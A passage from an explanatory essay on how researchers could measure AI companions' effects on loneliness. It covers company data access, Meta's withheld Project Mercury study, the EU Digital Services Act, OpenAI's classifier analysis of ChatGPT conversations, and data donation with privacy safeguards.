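A 12-year-old is still learning social skills that an adult who starts using a companion at 40 has practiced through decades of human conversation. Uhls and colleagues chose sixth-graders partly because children can already combine cues from faces, gestures and tone by early adolescence, but their ability to take another person's perspective is still changing a great deal. Lost practice would probably appear as a decline in adults, but in children it might appear only as slower improvement, which is easy to miss.

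Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teenager's social skill normally improves by 0.20 SD a year, but by only 0.10 SD a year if they use a companion heavily. After two years, the heavy user has improved by 0.20 SD but is 0.20 SD behind where they would have been without heavy use. Detecting that gap takes about 390 teenagers per group, by the sample-size formula used earlier. After one month, the gap is less than 0.01 SD, and detecting it would take more than 200,000 per group.

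Researchers can't reasonably assign children to confide in a companion for two years, so most of this evidence will have to come from cohort studies that test children before they start using one. The tests must suit the children's ages. In the Qrobot trial, 28 of the 40 children needed someone to read a questionnaire aloud. A face test that challenges a 9-year-old may be too easy at 16, so researchers would need to change the items gradually and keep some the same across ages. Otherwise, they could mistake a change in the test for a change in the child.

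## Access to company data

Questionnaires and tests can show how people are doing, but researchers also need to know how those people have used chatbots. The companies that run the chatbots have the most accurate records of this.

### What companies' records could add

People's estimates of their own screen time correlate only weakly with records from their devices. Company logs avoid this problem and also cover past use. If someone opened an account two years ago, researchers could survey that person's loneliness today and compare it with two years of recorded use. They would not know how lonely the person was at the start unless an earlier survey had measured it.

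Companies also run experiments constantly. In an A/B test, a company gives a random group of users a new version of its product and compares them with users of the old one. Suppose a company gave 500,000 random users a less flattering chatbot and left another 500,000 with the usual one. If only 2% of each group answered a loneliness survey, the company could detect a difference of 0.04 SD, by the sample-size formula used earlier. It could keep the two versions running and repeat the survey a year later.

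Such an experiment needs consent. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) argues that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and choose to take part. Requiring consent would make the sample smaller and less typical, but a company could still invite far more people than a university can.

Outsiders can get at this evidence in several ways, which give the company very different amounts of control.

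| Route | Who chooses the question | Who sees the raw data | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own research | The company | The company | The company |
| Partnership with academics | Both, by agreement | Usually only the company | Depends on the contract |
| EU Digital Services Act | Researchers, within legal limits | Approved researchers, for the data they request | Not the company, but a regulator can refuse or end access |
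| Orders from a regulator | The regulator | The regulator, if it asks for them | The regulator |
| Data donation | Researchers | Participants and researchers | Not the company |

### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a deactivation study called Project Mercury. According to internal documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Lawyers for American school districts quoted the documents in a November 2025 filing in a lawsuit against Meta and other companies. They allege that Meta then ended the research without publishing it, and internally blamed the results on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One staff researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, according to a Reuters report published by ThePrint, *US filings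 allege Meta shut down internal research* (2025).

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a reply quoted by LegalReader, he described the study as a pilot that was meant to overcome "expectation effects" but failed to. These are closely related to demand effects, but they also include cases where people really do feel better because they expected to.

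That is a reasonable criticism of the study, but a weak reason not to publish it. Nearly every deactivation experiment has the same problem, and readers can allow for it if they can see the results. When Reuters reported on the filing, the underlying documents were not public and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Outsiders therefore could not check how many people took part or how large the effects were, and no meta-analysis could include the study. If companies tend to publish reassuring studies and drop the others, the average published result will make their products look safer than they are.

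### Partnerships with academics

In the same year, Meta took part in a similar experiment whose results it had no right to block. The 2020 deactivation trials, which found small improvements in mood among people who left Facebook or Instagram, were part of a larger partnership on the US election. Allcott and colleagues explain that the outside academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text. The findings were probably published more because of the contract than because of any difference between the two studies.

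Meta's staff still controlled the raw data. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023, partly because the academics depended on Meta's employees to explain what data existed.

Meta also controlled the product during the research. One of the partnership's other experiments compared Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out, also in *Science*, that Meta had used emergency measures around the election to reduce misinformation in Facebook's feed. They argued that the usual feed therefore had less misinformation than normal, so the experiment could make Facebook's algorithm look better than it normally was.

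This could easily happen with chatbots, since a company might make its model less flattering halfway through a study of flattery. Researchers can't stop a company from updating its product, but a contract could require the company to give them a dated list of every change.

An earlier partnership shows the danger of relying on company data that outsiders can't check. Social Science One, founded in 2018, let academics apply to study Facebook data and publish without the company's approval. After an Italian researcher noticed that the figures in a large dataset didn't match others Facebook had published, the company admitted in 2021 that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings were unclear. Some researchers had been publishing results from the faulty data for years.

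Companies can also withdraw access they have granted voluntarily. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved researchers. Masiello (2025) notes in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation* that Meta has also disabled researchers' access to its products to stop them from collecting data independently.

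The Instagram wellbeing pilot may be a better model for chatbots. Meta announced it in 2024 with the Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit. Academics propose a study, and outside reviewers judge its design before anyone knows the results. People who agree to take part share records of their activity, such as how much time they spend on Instagram, but not their posts or messages. A similar scheme for ChatGPT or Replika could link a year of recorded use to repeated loneliness surveys without anyone reading the conversations. The company would still have to agree to take part.

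### A legal right to data in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act removes some of that dependence. It lets researchers request data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, explains in *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that researchers previously had to rely on the companies' voluntary schemes.

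Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to company data. Under paragraph 12, they apply directly to the company for data that is already publicly accessible. Under paragraph 4, a national regulator decides who gets data that is not public, such as the history of what a service recommended to people.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises how the second route works, based on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Researchers have to show that they need the data to study a "systemic risk" in the EU and can't get it another way. They must be free of commercial interests, meet strict security standards and submit plans for managing and protecting the data. They don't have to be based in the EU, but they must apply separately for each company's data.

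The regulator in the researchers' own country can help with the application. The regulator in the country where the company has its European base, usually Ireland, then makes the decision. It must weigh the value of the research against the company's concerns about security and confidentiality. According to Mondaq, it can also end access later if the researchers no longer meet the conditions.

The rules for access to non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *DSA*, 2025). By 16 September 2026, regulators had not approved any applications, according to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk that day. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using this kind of access to investigate Google. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless AlgorithmWatch had requested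 the data and was still waiting for it.

Access to public data has had problems too. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, found that researchers faced inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data in the first year. Enforcement has had some effect. In July 2026, the Commission accepted a plan from X, formerly Twitter, to improve transparency and researchers' access (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

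Companies and researchers may also disagree about what data companies are supposed to share. In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) points out that the law never defines "data", and that companies tend to interpret it as ready-made, anonymous totals. Totals would be of little use for studying delayed effects. Average use of a chatbot could stay at 20 minutes a day for a year while some people quit and others doubled their use. Researchers would need a separate history for each person, though they wouldn't need names.

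### Which chatbots the European law covers

On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the EU's Digital Services Act (Stanciuc (2026), *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental wellbeing, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. A study of loneliness would examine these risks.

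However, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that most of what people do with ChatGPT need not involve searching the web. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce, for example, is using the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not decided whether it is one. If OpenAI argues that chat is not covered, researchers who want to study companionship may face a legal dispute before they get any data.

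Researchers are unlikely to have ChatGPT data before 2028 if the first requests are made in January 2027 and take as long as earlier ones. The right to access public data won't help much in the meantime, because conversations with ChatGPT are private unless users share them.

Purpose-built companions mostly fall outside these rules. Character.AI had about 20 million users worldwide in late 2025, so it could not have reached the threshold of 45 million in the EU, and Replika is smaller. The law may therefore let researchers get data on the chatbot with the most users, but not on the apps whose users are most likely to be attached to a companion.

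OpenAI will also have to publish risk assessments and independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes such reports from other companies as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. OpenAI's reports could still be useful if they reveal what the company measures internally, since researchers can't request a dataset they don't know exists.

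### What American regulators collect

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how they test for and monitor harm, and how they make money from engagement.

These orders cover companions that the European law does not, but the answers go to the agency, which decides what to publish. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024. At the same pace, a report on companions would appear in 2029. Even a prompt report would describe the companies' practices and would not give researchers records they could link to loneliness scores.

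California's first companion law, as passed in 2025, requires companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. Companies must state how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe how they respond to suicidal thoughts. They must leave out anything that identifies a user.

Those counts will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 10,000 referrals one year and 15,000 the next, its users may have become more distressed, but the company may also have gained users or started to detect distress more reliably. The state would need at least the number of users and the date of any change in detection to distinguish these explanations. The reports will also not cover loneliness.

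### What OpenAI found in ChatGPT conversations

The most detailed study of a chatbot company's own records is by Phang and colleagues. OpenAI employees were its main authors, working with researchers from the MIT Media Lab. The study combined the four-week randomised trial that Fang and colleagues reported separately with an analysis of more than 3 million conversations between ordinary users and ChatGPT.

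No person read those conversations. The researchers wrote instructions for 25 automated classifiers, each of which used a language model to check for one thing, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support or whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers first checked for themes such as loneliness or dependence. The other 20 checked for specific signs, but only in conversations where a related theme had turned up. The system kept the labels and did not store the text for the study.

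The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected it to encourage emotional use. Each day, they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a group of "power users", whom they followed. These power users sent about four times as many messages on average as a comparison group of randomly chosen voice users, according to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025).

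Emotional use was concentrated in a small minority of users. For most classifiers, most of the roughly 6,000 power users in the detailed analysis showed signs of emotional use in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or in none. Among the top tenth, the classifiers detected these signs regularly, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations. These people are presumably the most likely to experience any strong effect.

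The researchers also followed the power users for up to three months. For most, the share of conversations with emotional signs stayed level or fell, but for a small number it rose. This is weak evidence against the idea that users generally become more dependent over time. People entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use, so if such days are also more emotional, some decline would follow even if nothing else changed. The trends also covered only people who had used ChatGPT on at least 14 days, about half of the group.

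### Linking the labels to a survey

Phang and colleagues also showed some users a short survey inside ChatGPT and received 4,076 responses. They linked the answers to the labels through OpenAI's internal user IDs. After they limited the analysis to people who mostly chatted in English, only about 400 users had both survey answers and labels. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations in which they expressed affection, sought support or treated it as human.

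That result suggests the classifiers detect something real. But the survey measured people's attitudes to ChatGPT and had no loneliness scale, so the study could link logs only to those attitudes and can't show whether people with more emotional conversations became lonelier. The survey also appeared only on ChatGPT's website. It would have missed many of the people it was meant for, because Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

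Automated labels are least reliable for rare events. Suppose 100 of 10,000 hypothetical conversations are about loneliness. A classifier that catches 90 of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 288 conversations, 198 of which aren't about loneliness. The researchers describe their labels as a guide to general patterns, not as precise descriptions of individual conversations. OpenAI published the classifiers' instructions, so others can test them on different conversations, but outsiders can't check how well they worked on the original conversations.

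The study also shows that researchers can draw wrong conclusions from logs even when the labels are right. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers detected emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice users showed more of these signs. The difference in the logs probably arose because people who wanted an emotional conversation chose voice, rather than because voice made them more emotional.

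OpenAI's involvement made the study possible but limits how far others can verify it. The findings were not especially flattering to the company, since very heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence. But OpenAI's staff chose which users and features to study in its logs. A company whose employees lead a project can also usually decide whether to release it, so readers can't tell from one such paper what else the company has found.

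### Data donation

Researchers can ask users for their data instead of asking the company. In data donation, people request their own records from a company and pass them to researchers. *Health psychology in the age of social media* (Gültzow, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies have a legal duty to give people a copy of their data on request. Many chatbots also have a button for exporting conversations.

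A study of AI companions might work as follows. Participants fill in a loneliness survey, request their records and download the file. A program on their own computer extracts what the study needs, such as the date and length of each conversation, and deletes everything else. Participants review the extracted data, remove anything they don't want to share, give their consent and send the rest. The researchers then match the data to the survey with a random code.

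This gives researchers years of past usage records from any company whose users can export them, including companion app companies too small for the European law to cover. Researchers can also collect one person's records from several chatbots, which no single company could supply.

The difficulty with data donation is getting a representative group of people through all the steps. Gültzow and colleagues describe a study in which participants were more successful when a researcher helped them over a video call. They also warn that donors tend to be younger, know more about algorithms and use more platforms. In the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues, only about a fifth of users shared their chats, and those who did had lower wellbeing than those who refused. If unhappy heavy users are more willing to donate than happy ones, the donated records will make heavy use look worse than it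 is.

If researchers surveyed everyone before mentioning data donation, they would at least learn how donors differ from non-donors. More people would probably donate if researchers asked only for the dates and times of conversations rather than their content. The exported files may still be incomplete because people delete conversations, possibly the most revealing ones.

Few people remember everything they told a chatbot over two years, so they can't give fully informed consent to share their records until they see them. Only one user takes part in these conversations, which is why Masiello, whose firm advises AI companies, argues that chatbot records raise fewer privacy problems than social media. But users also discuss other people. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cope with a sister's drinking, for example, has shared information about the sister without her consent.

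Researchers who collect the text must also decide in advance what to do if it contains suicidal thoughts. By the time they read a message, it may be months old. They could have software check each donation as it arrives and contact people who may be at risk, but they need to tell participants beforehand. Studying teenagers is harder because a parent who has to give permission may expect to see the conversations too.

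### Using private conversations safely

People tell AI companions things they would never post on Facebook, so removing names is not enough to protect their privacy. A conversation that mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job could still identify someone.

One safeguard is a secure room, usually a protected computer system where researchers can analyze the data but not copy it. Staff check every result before it leaves. They might allow an average for 500 people but refuse one for a group of three, since anyone who knew two of the values could work out the third. It would be better for a university or regulator to do this checking than the company, which could delay an unwelcome result for months.

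Another safeguard is to have software replace each conversation with a label or a short summary. In their trial, whose participants had consented to close analysis, Phang and colleagues used one language model to summarise each conversation in a sentence and another to sort the sentences into 15 topics. Summaries can still contain private details, so labels are safer, but researchers can use labels only to answer questions that someone thought of in advance. If the software deleted the text and researchers later wanted to know whether companions had discouraged people from seeing friends, they couldn't check.

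Researchers may not need the text of conversations to study loneliness. Suppose 5,000 users agree to take part in a year-long study, and each gets a random code. The company sends an independent data centre each person's code, weekly minutes of use and share of conversations with emotional signs, but not the conversations themselves. The research team sends the centre the same codes with the users' loneliness scores, so the company never sees the scores. The centre joins the two files, removes the codes and lets the researchers analyse the result in a secure room.

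A precise weekly record might still be unique to one person, so the data centre could round the figures or add random noise, though both reduce accuracy. If the noise varies as much as real use does between people, it reduces a correlation between use and another measure to about 71% of its true size (1 ÷ √2). Researchers would then need roughly twice as many participants to detect the correlation. A large company could provide them more easily than a small data donation study could.

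### Rival apps and life offline

A company's records cover only its own products. In the 2020 trials, Allcott and colleagues tracked participants' phones to see which other apps people used after leaving Facebook. Meta's logs would have included the extra minutes on Instagram, but not those on TikTok or in a web browser. Likewise, if someone moves from ChatGPT to Replika, they will seem from OpenAI's records to have given up on AI companionship, when they may have become more involved in it.

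Logs also contain very little information about users' lives offline. A user who messaged every evening and then stopped may have made friends, started a night job or become too depressed to type. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in users' lives had caused emotional use to increase. Some users mention their friends in conversation, but a classifier can't count social contact that users don't mention.

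Exact records of use also do not settle what causes what. In the trial that Phang and colleagues analysed, people who began with less social contact used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more tended to lose contact (−0.22). But those who began with the least contact tended to gain a little. The researchers suggest regression to the mean, in which people who score unusually low at first tend to score closer to average the next time. Without repeated surveys of the same people, a researcher with perfect logs could easily mistake that change for an effect of the chatbot.
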